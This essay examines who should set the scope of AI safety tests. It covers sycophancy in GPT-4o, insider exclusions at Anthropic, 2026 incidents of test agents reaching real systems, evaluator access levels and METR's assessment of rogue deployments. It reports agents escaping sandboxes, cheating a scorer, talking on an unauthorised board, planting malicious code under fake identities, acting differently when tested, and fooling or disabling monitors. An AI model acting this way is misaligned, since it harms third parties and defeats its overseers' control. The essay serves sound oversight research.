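The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the experimenters made it write messages as short as theirs and at the same pace, which suggests that its advantage came from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Inaccurate claims were roughly as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell them apart.

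In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect was no longer detectable. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision to give about four and a half months later.

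These results weaken any claim that persuasion can't be measured, although a shift in attitude after a 14-minute paid conversation falls short of severe harm. They support the "net new" criterion, at least for cheap persuasion by text, since the AI was more persuasive than every class of human expert. They don't come close to showing thousands of deaths. The fading also suggests that much of the harm would be temporary, though someone who votes the next day can't change that vote after the effect wears off.

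The 2026 study isn't grounds for condemning the 2025 decision, because its results didn't exist yet and OpenAI's argument about severity still stands. But the framework also has a list of research categories for capabilities that fall short of the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. Nuclear and radiological risks are on it because OpenAI can't fully study them without classified information. Persuasion is not, and OpenAI didn't explain why it left a capability it had been tracking off this list too. A reviewer could have asked for that explanation in April 2025.

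Like OpenAI, Anthropic set persuasion aside. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable, the company acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models but considered the capability "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments. OpenAI also based its five criteria partly on a framework by Meta. If companies borrow criteria from each other, they will tend to leave out the same harms, and a reviewer who compares a scope with industry practice won't notice the gap.

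### The GPT-4o update

Ten days after OpenAI published its new criteria, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within three days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a sycophantic update got through the company's checks. OpenAI reviews updates with automated tests, hands-on sessions by experienced staff, safety tests and a trial on a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user. No test used to approve launches tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI hadn't told its hands-on testers to look for it. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but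 had not made that work part of the launch process.

The scope of the safety tests was at fault. Staff at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's own rules for model behaviour discouraged it. The problem was still missed because the researchers who studied it were not the staff who approved launches, and because the safety tests were designed to find harms caused by attackers.

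The new Preparedness Framework wouldn't have closed the gap. It covers incremental updates if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, but flattery is a change in behaviour. Fortune (2025) reported a related complaint from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models that a company has trained further. The GPT-4o update was further training of this kind, and part of it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, who sometimes prefer to hear that they are right.

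OpenAI also made a mistake unrelated to the scope. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company weighed this against good test results and favourable reactions in the user trial, and released the update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* concludes that OpenAI didn't test for sycophancy before the rollout. That is true of formal tests, but testers did notice something in the open-ended sessions. A wider scope would have helped only if managers had been willing to act on the findings.

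Hindsight affects judgements of how much harm could come from leaving out a sycophancy test. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. A reviewer in early 2025 could have insisted on the test without foreseeing how many people would confide in the product.

The case also shows how a high bar for severity can leave out harm that is large in total. Suppose 200 million people use a chatbot and a bad update makes a serious personal crisis worse for one in 50,000 of them, or 4,000 people. If their injuries were grave, the harm would be about the scale that OpenAI defines as severe. But it would build up one conversation at a time, and the company could stop it by withdrawing the update, so it would probably fail the fifth criterion. The shop tests frequent, minor failures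 and misses rare, serious ones, while a framework like OpenAI's can miss harms that are small for each person but very common. Those harms need some other process.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treating behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as possible reasons to block a release.

### Anthropic's insiders

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons needs protection at a level called ASL-3. ASL-3 includes a security standard meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who had the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards.

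The standard requires Anthropic to guard against thieves including criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that don't single Anthropic out. State programmes that do target Anthropic are out of scope, along with about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic broadened a footnote that had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded every "sophisticated" insider, whether or not a state was involved, and defined the term as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The company described the change as minor. About a week later it announced that it had put ASL-3 into effect for its new model, Claude Opus 4, a step it describes in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

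Anthropic had kept employees with limited access in scope and excluded those with broader access. Critics objected to the timing and size of the change. Outsiders didn't know how many employees had the broader access, and if many did, the change wasn't "minor".

The policy excludes the strongest outside attackers because Anthropic expected further testing to confirm that the model wouldn't add much to what they could already do. That reasoning is sound for a state with its own weapons scientists, but it doesn't work for insiders, because an employee with access to the weights could sell them to a criminal gang or a terrorist group, both of which are in scope. By excluding the employee, Anthropic also excluded one of the most direct routes open to attackers it had promised to stop. The footnote contains no separate reason for excluding insiders, though Anthropic does promise there to strengthen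 protection as it prepares for higher security levels.

This criticism didn't require hindsight, since some people made it on the day the footnote changed. The scope was at fault, at least in its reasoning. Anthropic may have had controls on these employees that the standard didn't require, and it is hard to protect weights from people whose work depends on them. A company that admits it can't yet do this is more useful to its readers than one that claims it can. But an honest account would record the risk as open, and a casual reader wouldn't learn that from the statement that a model "meets ASL-3".

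The exclusion also affects testing. The standard calls for independent, "broadly scoped" tests by expert red teams, but a team that tested only against the listed attackers would have no reason to start with an administrator's login. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026.

### Test environments in 2026

In the accidents of summer 2026, AI agents under test reached real systems. These accidents involved the one exclusion in the table that builders rarely write down. For each accident, it matters whether the people in charge had tested the barrier around the exercise or assumed it worked.

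In the exercise that the security firm Irregular ran for OpenAI, the organizers seem to have assumed that the test environment was isolated. Either nobody checked the isolation after the configuration error, or the check missed an open connection. Somebody could also have looked up the fictional target's name and found the real website within a minute.

The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, so it relied on instructions instead of a barrier. Those instructions covered which systems the agents should attack but not what else they might do along the way, which implicitly excluded that other behaviour from the scope.

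OpenAI's own July evaluation, which outside investigators later examined, ended inside the network of Hugging Face. Whatever checks OpenAI had made, the barrier failed.

OpenAI had described the general danger in writing more than a year earlier, though it would be unfair to expect the testers to have predicted the particular routes the agents took. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI warned that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to work alone for long periods might get past the company's sandboxes (closed environments for running software) and monitoring, which could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. Under the same framework, a model with "High" cyber capability needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. The framework's examples of uses that need assessment include public releases and agents deployed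 internally, but not the evaluations themselves. Yet in an evaluation of hacking ability, a company deliberately encourages a model to attack things, often with some safeguards switched off.

The three accidents therefore show a fault in scoping, though a less serious one for the UK institute, which was trying a realistic set-up and has published what went wrong. The shop could make the same mistake. If its test copy of the refund assistant still has the live password for the payment processor, every fake refund a tester obtains will send out real money. A reviewer could ask the shop to show, before the red team starts, that a refund approved on the copy pays out no money.

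## Whether outsiders know enough to choose what to test

Builders often object to outside scopes because they think someone who has seen only the finished product will spend the testing budget on the wrong things. For example, a reviewer who asks whether a test refund pays out real money has to know that the copy of the assistant can reach the payment processor. OpenAI gives much the same reason for letting its internal teams make the first choices about what to test. Outsiders reply that they would know more if builders shared more information.

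Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) give each side some support in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They write that developers test with "deeper system visibility and operational context", but that the pace and commercial pressure of the work can leave developers with blind spots. They also cite a UK government paper from September 2025, according to which evaluators struggle to get the information they need, partly because companies worry about security and trade secrets.

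So neither side thinks an uninformed tester chooses well. They disagree about whether builders could inform outsiders without unacceptable drawbacks, and whether informed outsiders would see things the builders miss.

### Three levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, look separately at what an outside evaluator can do with a model, what the company reveals about it, and how much time the evaluator gets. With black-box access, the evaluator sends questions and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word. White-box access gives access to the model's internal states while it works. The paper combines model access, information and time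 into three access levels.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, including early versions, versions without safety training, and the option to switch off filters | Also word probabilities, and retraining on the evaluator's own data | Also internal states, and control over what the retraining rewards |
| Information | Sensitive topics in the training data, standing instructions, tools, safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Also the detailed methods of internal tests | Also full internal reports and transcripts |
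| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A release decision that depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues wanted to define the "appropriate" access that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give, since the Code doesn't define it. The 20 days come from the Code. Companies had been giving much less, and the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model (one whose weights the company keeps to itself). They relied on public documents, so they may have missed access that some evaluators had.

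More access reduces two kinds of error, the first of which is missing a danger. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen may be unable to, or it may be following its safety training. An evaluator who can only question the public version may not be able to tell which. Access to a version without safety training removes much of the doubt.

Word probabilities help evaluators measure rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it, and would need about 3,000 attempts to cut that to 5%. An evaluator who can see the probability of each word in the answer can multiply them to calculate the chance directly. This works only for the exact wording the evaluator thought to check, and a dangerous answer can take many forms.

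The second kind of error is a false alarm, in which an evaluator concludes that a model has a dangerous ability it lacks. An evaluator with only a week may not have time to repeat a surprising result or find out how the model got it. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was too high, and it came down only because people checked how the model had succeeded.

Most of these gains make an already chosen test more accurate. Information about the system probably matters more for choosing what to test. A list of the sensitive subjects in the training data suggests which abilities to check. A list of known weaknesses and past incidents, which Charnock and colleagues include even in their most limited grade of disclosure, shows where the system has failed before. An outsider with white-box access to the refund assistant's language model would still know nothing about the clerk who can raise the refund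 limit.

Both are less useful when time is short. As the paper points out, evaluators with a few days can't make use of a large pile of documents. A company could hand over everything it has, ask for results within days, and get roughly the same test as if it had handed over nothing.

### What each kind of access puts at risk

Companies say that giving outsiders more access increases the risk of leaks. Hurel and colleagues tried to assess this risk more rigorously. They held three workshops in late 2025 with evaluators, AI companies and security specialists, consulted 39 experts in all, and rated how much each kind of access would help someone steal, copy, tamper with or misuse a closed model. A "high" rating means the access is a primary route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it.

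The table's six rows and ratings come from their matrix, but the middle column is inferred from what each kind of access contains.

| What the outsider gets | Use in choosing what to test | Risks rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Reveals behaviour, not causes | Bypassing the safeguards |
| Standing instructions and settings | Reveals what the system may do | None |
| Internal test results | Reveals what the company tried, and so what it didn't | Accidental exposure |
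| Training data | Suggests what the model may have learned | Copying the company's methods, accidental exposure |
| Reading the model's internals | Small | Theft of the model, accidental exposure |
| Changing the model's internals | Small | Tampering, bypassing the safeguards, use in real attacks, access that outlasts the evaluation |

The access that helps most in choosing tests poses fairly little security risk. Hurel and colleagues conclude that question-and-answer access and internal test results carry the lowest overall risk, while the ability to change a model's internals carries the highest. A builder could therefore refuse to let outsiders retrain its model and still tell them enough to write a sensible scope.

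I wouldn't rely on this too heavily, because the authors call their ratings "indicative" and some of the threats are theoretical. Google supported the project, though I see no sign in the ratings that this favoured secrecy. A leaked internal list of unfixed weaknesses would also do a lot of damage, even if a leak is unlikely. Hurel and colleagues suggest controls including secure environments for sensitive material, accounts that expire automatically and logs of what evaluators look at. Charnock and colleagues add that companies in other industries let auditors read documents in a room on the premises.

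Both papers also recommend that evaluators get only the access they need for their task. This is ordinary security practice, but it works badly when the task is to write the scope. An outsider who hasn't seen the internal test results can't say which of them matter. If the company solves this by writing the scope first, the outsider learns only what bears on the company's questions.

Builders could instead grant access in two stages. Outsiders would first read documents, interview staff and write a scope, all without using the model. The company would then provide whatever model access the scope called for. Neither paper proposes this, but the RUSI ratings suggest that the first stage would be less risky.

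### When the model recognises the test

In May 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* that outsiders need much more than documents. The paper is about evaluation awareness, some models' ability to tell a test from real use and behave differently in each.

Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to measure how speculating that it was in a test affected its behavior. When they removed passages containing this speculation, o3's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could only send o3 questions would have recorded a rate of about 13.2% and had no way to discover the higher one.

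Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough either, because the model can think it is being tested without writing that down. Anthropic examined the internal states of its model Mythos Preview and found signs of unwritten evaluation awareness 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have, at minimum, access to the raw reasoning, the internal states and versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to retrain the model. It also wants them to have an equivalent of any technique the company has for making its model treat a test as real.

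Apollo works with the leading AI companies on tests before release, so it would benefit from the access it asks for. The o3 experiment is still persuasive, because the two teams changed the reasoning directly and the behaviour moved in the expected direction both times. But it supports builders as well as outsiders. If tests run without inside access can be off by nearly half, a builder has a fair reason to distrust a scope that relies on them.

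Apollo's last recommendation is parity, meaning outsiders should get the same kinds of access that the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. This would stop a company from testing thoroughly in private and offering outsiders a shallow test. But parity takes the company's testing as the standard. If the company never looked inside the model for signs of deception, parity alone wouldn't entitle outsiders to look either, so the fixed minimum protects better against such gaps.

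### What METR chose to examine at four companies

METR has run the fullest trial so far of a scope designed by an outside evaluator. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to periodically assess the risk of losing control of AI systems at each company as a whole, rather than model by model, and to combine the results into a public report on the industry.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge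 or permission.

It split the question into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, summarises the evidence for each.

| Question | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what could the agents do? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, companies' accounts of internal use | Projects that take experts days or weeks, if progress is cheap to check; weaker at strategy and stealth |
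| Motive: would they try? | Incidents from public reports, from the companies in private, and from METR's own tests | They routinely deceived or overstepped limits to finish hard tasks; METR knew of no serious grab for long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
| Opportunity: could they succeed? | Companies' monitoring arrangements, facts about model design, experiments on misleading reasoning | Monitors caught many harmful actions but varied in quality, and could be disabled or fooled |

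METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have kept a large one hidden from an active investigation or protected one against a determined effort to shut it down.

Outsiders can choose a question even when they need a company's inside knowledge to answer it. METR wanted to know whether a company could catch a misbehaving agent by reading its reasoning, which depends on whether the agent could do the hard thinking without writing it down. METR learned from the companies' information about their models' design that none of the models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. It could not have established this by asking the models questions. METR relied on the companies' word for some facts, including that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look readable.

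METR's choice of target looks good in hindsight. Most outside testing had focused on a single model around the time of its release, but METR looked at agents working inside companies. About two months after it published, agents in one of OpenAI's internal evaluations attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had started those agents itself, so they were not a rogue deployment in METR's strict sense. The choice also doesn't prove that only an outsider would have thought of it, because OpenAI's own framework had mentioned the danger a year earlier.

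The companies kept some control over what the public would learn. METR wrote a private report for each, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. None had the right to approve the public report, and METR describes this as an improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

METR acknowledges that any company could have left the pilot without public notice before approving its disclosures, so readers can't know whether a fifth company began and dropped out. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It attributes some of this to its need for good working relationships.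 METR takes no payment for such work, though companies provide access and free use of their models.

The report therefore could not establish which of the four had the worst problem, and METR says it did not design the pilot to provide "robust accountability". The findings also cover only one month, from mid-February to mid-March 2026. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible over the following months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

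Even so, METR was in a much stronger position than during its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude, which it published in March 2023. METR later said that it should not be considered to have "audited" either model, and called the work informal pilots or research collaborations. A nondisclosure agreement covered all of it, METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to affect a release.

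METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. It could not retrain GPT-4 and never saw the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solve problems better. OpenAI acknowledged that the earlier versions had been limited partly because they lacked these abilities. Builders say that outsiders test the wrong things, and in a sense METR did, but only because OpenAI had given it earlier versions.

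Three years later METR chose the question, saw the models that companies were using internally, and published without their approval. It also tested Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents from inside the company in early 2026. But it still relies on companies for nearly all of this work. Of the 22 assessments on METR's website, 19 were done in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download.

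### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gave outsiders deep access under narrower terms. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days to gain an independent understanding of how the agents had behaved.

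Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board. Even if the three investigators had read for eight hours on each of the six days, they would have had only about seven seconds per message. They must have sampled the messages or relied on software, quite possibly AI, to read most of them. Either method is a sensible way to find out what a large group of agents was doing, but a poor way to rule out something rare.

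OpenAI also set part of the scope. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, gives figures for 7 to 13 July, "the period OpenAI defined as in-scope for this incident". Redwood Research (2026), under the same title, lists the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. With either set of dates, checking whether the agents had done something similar in May would have been out of scope. The report says that, apart from exceptions it notes, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

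METR did not present this as a full inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full inquiry would cover the conditions of the incident, the safeguards in place, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. It would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned remedies dealt with the cause. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and thinks narrower investigations are still useful because they can establish basic facts sooner.

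The investigators' work under these terms is some evidence that outsiders can cope with a company's internal material. The three had never run OpenAI's systems, yet within six days on site they could describe how the agents had built a cheat for the evaluation within four hours and then spent days trying to trick the scorer. They had studied this kind of behaviour for years, so a less specialised team might have needed much longer. It is harder to say whether they would have chosen the same six days and the same dates themselves.

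### What went wrong at UK AISI

Outsiders also make serious mistakes. In July 2026 cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), agents with live internet access acted against real people and organisations. AISI (2026) says its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. But the activity had begun on 25 July, according to the institute's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, so it continued for up to three days before anyone stopped it.

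Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, cites AISI's report of 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online identities to press the project to accept it. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. It isn't sure how far the model recognised that its targets were real.

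The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some normal safety controls, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. It had a good reason to switch them off, since a model with its safeguards on may not show what it can do.

Starting with a small, closely watched batch of runs would probably have exposed the problem. Unsanctioned actions occurred in about 8% of runs. If every run had carried that risk, a first batch of 25 would have had an 88% chance of including at least one such action. The true figure would depend on how many of the 25 used Mythos 5.

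Inside knowledge seems to have been a weak protection against the sort of mistake AISI made, which has more to do with how carefully testers set limits and watch the agents. The builders may have had records of similar behaviour that they had not passed on. But METR had reported in May that agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their limits, and its examples included using exploits to get onto the internet. Anyone planning a hard hacking exercise in July could have read that. OpenAI, which had all the inside knowledge there was about its own models, had also lost control of an evaluation earlier that month.

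The incident weakens any assumption that an independent scope is a safe one. An outsider who writes the scope also has to set those limits, and can set them badly. AISI called the episode "a serious security incident that warrants scrutiny, transparency, and action", in a statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. It also asked readers to interpret the incident with "caution and nuance", according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. The count of 19 comes from AISI's own investigation, so AISI should face the same questions about independence as a builder that investigated itself.

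### Two scopes for one system

Comparing these cases can't settle the dispute, because they involved different systems, budgets and access. A direct test would need several teams to examine the same system under different scopes.

Suppose a company lets three teams of similar skill test the same product for ten days each. The first team follows the company's scope. The second writes its own scope from public information. The third also writes its own, but first spends two days with the company's internal test results, incident records and staff. No team sees another's work. A judge rates the seriousness of each flaw without knowing which team found it.

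If the third team found many more serious flaws than the second, inside knowledge would matter, as builders say, and builders could share it, as outsiders say. If those two teams did equally well, inside knowledge would matter less than builders say. If the first team did better than both, the case for letting builders write the scope would be much stronger, at least for products of that kind.

The overlap between the teams' findings would also help estimate how many flaws both teams had missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. The same method can be applied to the earlier example of two teams that found 40 flaws each. If 35 of those flaws overlap, the estimated total is 40 × 40 ÷ 35, or about 46, of which the teams have found 45. If only 5 overlap, the estimated total is 320, of which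 they have found 75.

The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that one team finding a flaw doesn't change the other's chance of finding it. Teams that think alike will find the same flaws, so the estimate will come out too low. The method also works only for the parts of the system that both scopes cover. For the rest, the judge would have to examine what each team found in places the other wasn't allowed to test or didn't think of testing.

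One trial wouldn't be enough, because a single clever tester could determine the result. The organisers would need to repeat it on several systems and move the teams between scopes. They would also need to use a scope the company wrote before it agreed to take part, since a company that knows it is in a contest will probably write a broader one than usual.

An easier version needs no new testing. A company could take a product it released a year ago, give an outsider the internal documents as they stood before the release, and ask for a scope. It could then compare that scope and its own original with the flaws found after the release. The flaws would have to be ones the outsider hadn't heard about, since anyone scoping the GPT-4o update today, for example, would already know to include sycophancy.

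## Whether an evaluator chosen by the builder can widen the scope

A company that gives an outside evaluator its internal documents also chooses the evaluator, and that choice can settle the scope before anyone writes it down. Suppose a shop asks five security firms how they would test its refund assistant, and two say they would want the login of the clerk who can raise the refund limit. If the shop picked a firm at random, there would be a 40% chance that the test included the clerk's login. If the manager finds the request far-fetched and hires one of the other three, the chance is zero. This can happen even if all five firms are honest and the one she hires tests everything else very well.

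In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI invited evaluators they had chosen to work inside their companies. These embedded evaluators see more than outside testers usually do, so they have a better chance of noticing what the builder left out of the scope. Their agreements determine whether they may investigate it. The oldest agreement was about a month old in mid-November, so the evidence so far is mostly the terms of the agreements rather than findings.

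### What Amodei and Altman promised

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. Embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

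Amodei also wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". Both phrases appear in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which carries Reuters reporting.

Access like an employee's could widen a scope considerably, because an employee can hear about a problem over lunch, open the relevant files and ask questions that nobody assigned. But OpenAI also said in September that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and that companies should be able to protect sensitive information. An evaluator who has to stay within an agreed scope can't investigate as freely as an employee, so it was doubtful from the start that OpenAI could keep Altman's promise in full.

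The bargaining that followed was mostly about publication. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One of them said the parties had discussed having company staff observe the embedded teams, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, while it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve the full text.

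The sources are anonymous, and by 8 October the talks with Anthropic had apparently moved on. But the difficulty is real, because a fact about how a company trains its models can be both a trade secret and the reason to think a model is dangerous.

### Accenture and the researchers' letter

On 18 September, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said Faculty's work would include evaluating and red-teaming its models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic would fund Accenture's work directly, though it said that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources".

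Accenture and Anthropic were already commercial partners. In December 2025 they had set up a joint business group to help large firms adopt Anthropic's model, Claude. An evaluator in that position has reason to stay on good terms with the builder, because it wants the evaluation work to continue and earns money when businesses buy Claude. It also has a reason to be strict, because a consulting firm caught softening a report would lose other clients' trust. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. In September Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report, so it was too early to say whether Faculty would have any freedom over the scope.

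On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, signed a public letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At minimum, they wanted evaluators not to be owned or governed by a leading AI company, do other significant business with one, or accept any payment that depends on their findings. They also asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers had signed by mid-October.

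Accenture's sales partnership is hard to reconcile with the condition on other business. METR does better on the letter's tests. Anthropic was in talks with METR about METR taking part with its own money, and METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has still questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The letter's financial conditions don't cover these ties, which are hard to avoid in such a small field.

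Those conditions also don't affect who picks the evaluator. Even if all five security firms met them, the shop's manager could still hire one that hadn't asked about the clerk.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Embedded evaluators depend on employees to tell them what the documents leave out. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI's relations with three such employees broke down shortly before it signed its agreements.

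On 1 October OpenAI said it had parted ways with three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

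A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and each gave a public account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials.

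OpenAI's research leaders answered on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). OpenAI also said it forgives good-faith mistakes and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

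Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, which it may have good reason to keep private, and the researchers know only what the company told them. The effect on scoping depends less on who is right than on how other employees respond. An OpenAI employee who read both accounts would know that three colleagues had lost their jobs in a dispute that touched on what they told outside evaluators, but not exactly where they went wrong. A careful employee would say less, even to an evaluator the company had invited.

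Balesni also said that before he left, external auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to access and scope. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate after Altman's public commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, quotes him as saying that nobody had a good answer.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on AI alignment risks.

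METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. A Reuters report published by NDTV says Anthropic can't veto these findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction it thinks goes too far, without revealing the redacted text.

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to the evaluators. The limit on architecture could matter a good deal, because METR relied on information about how models are built when it concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report* that none could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it tries to share such details after internal approval when the stakes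 justify it. METR's team also works separately, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see its material.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. In the lowest tier, evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. METR is in the top tier, with employee-like access and publication rights similar to those in the middle tier.

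SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If SecureBio thought another chapter had a worse gap, its agreement would give it no way to investigate, and it would need permission to mention the gap. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review. There is a reasonable case for starting a new evaluator on a small job, but the arrangement means SecureBio has to write its report while Anthropic decides whether to expand its role.

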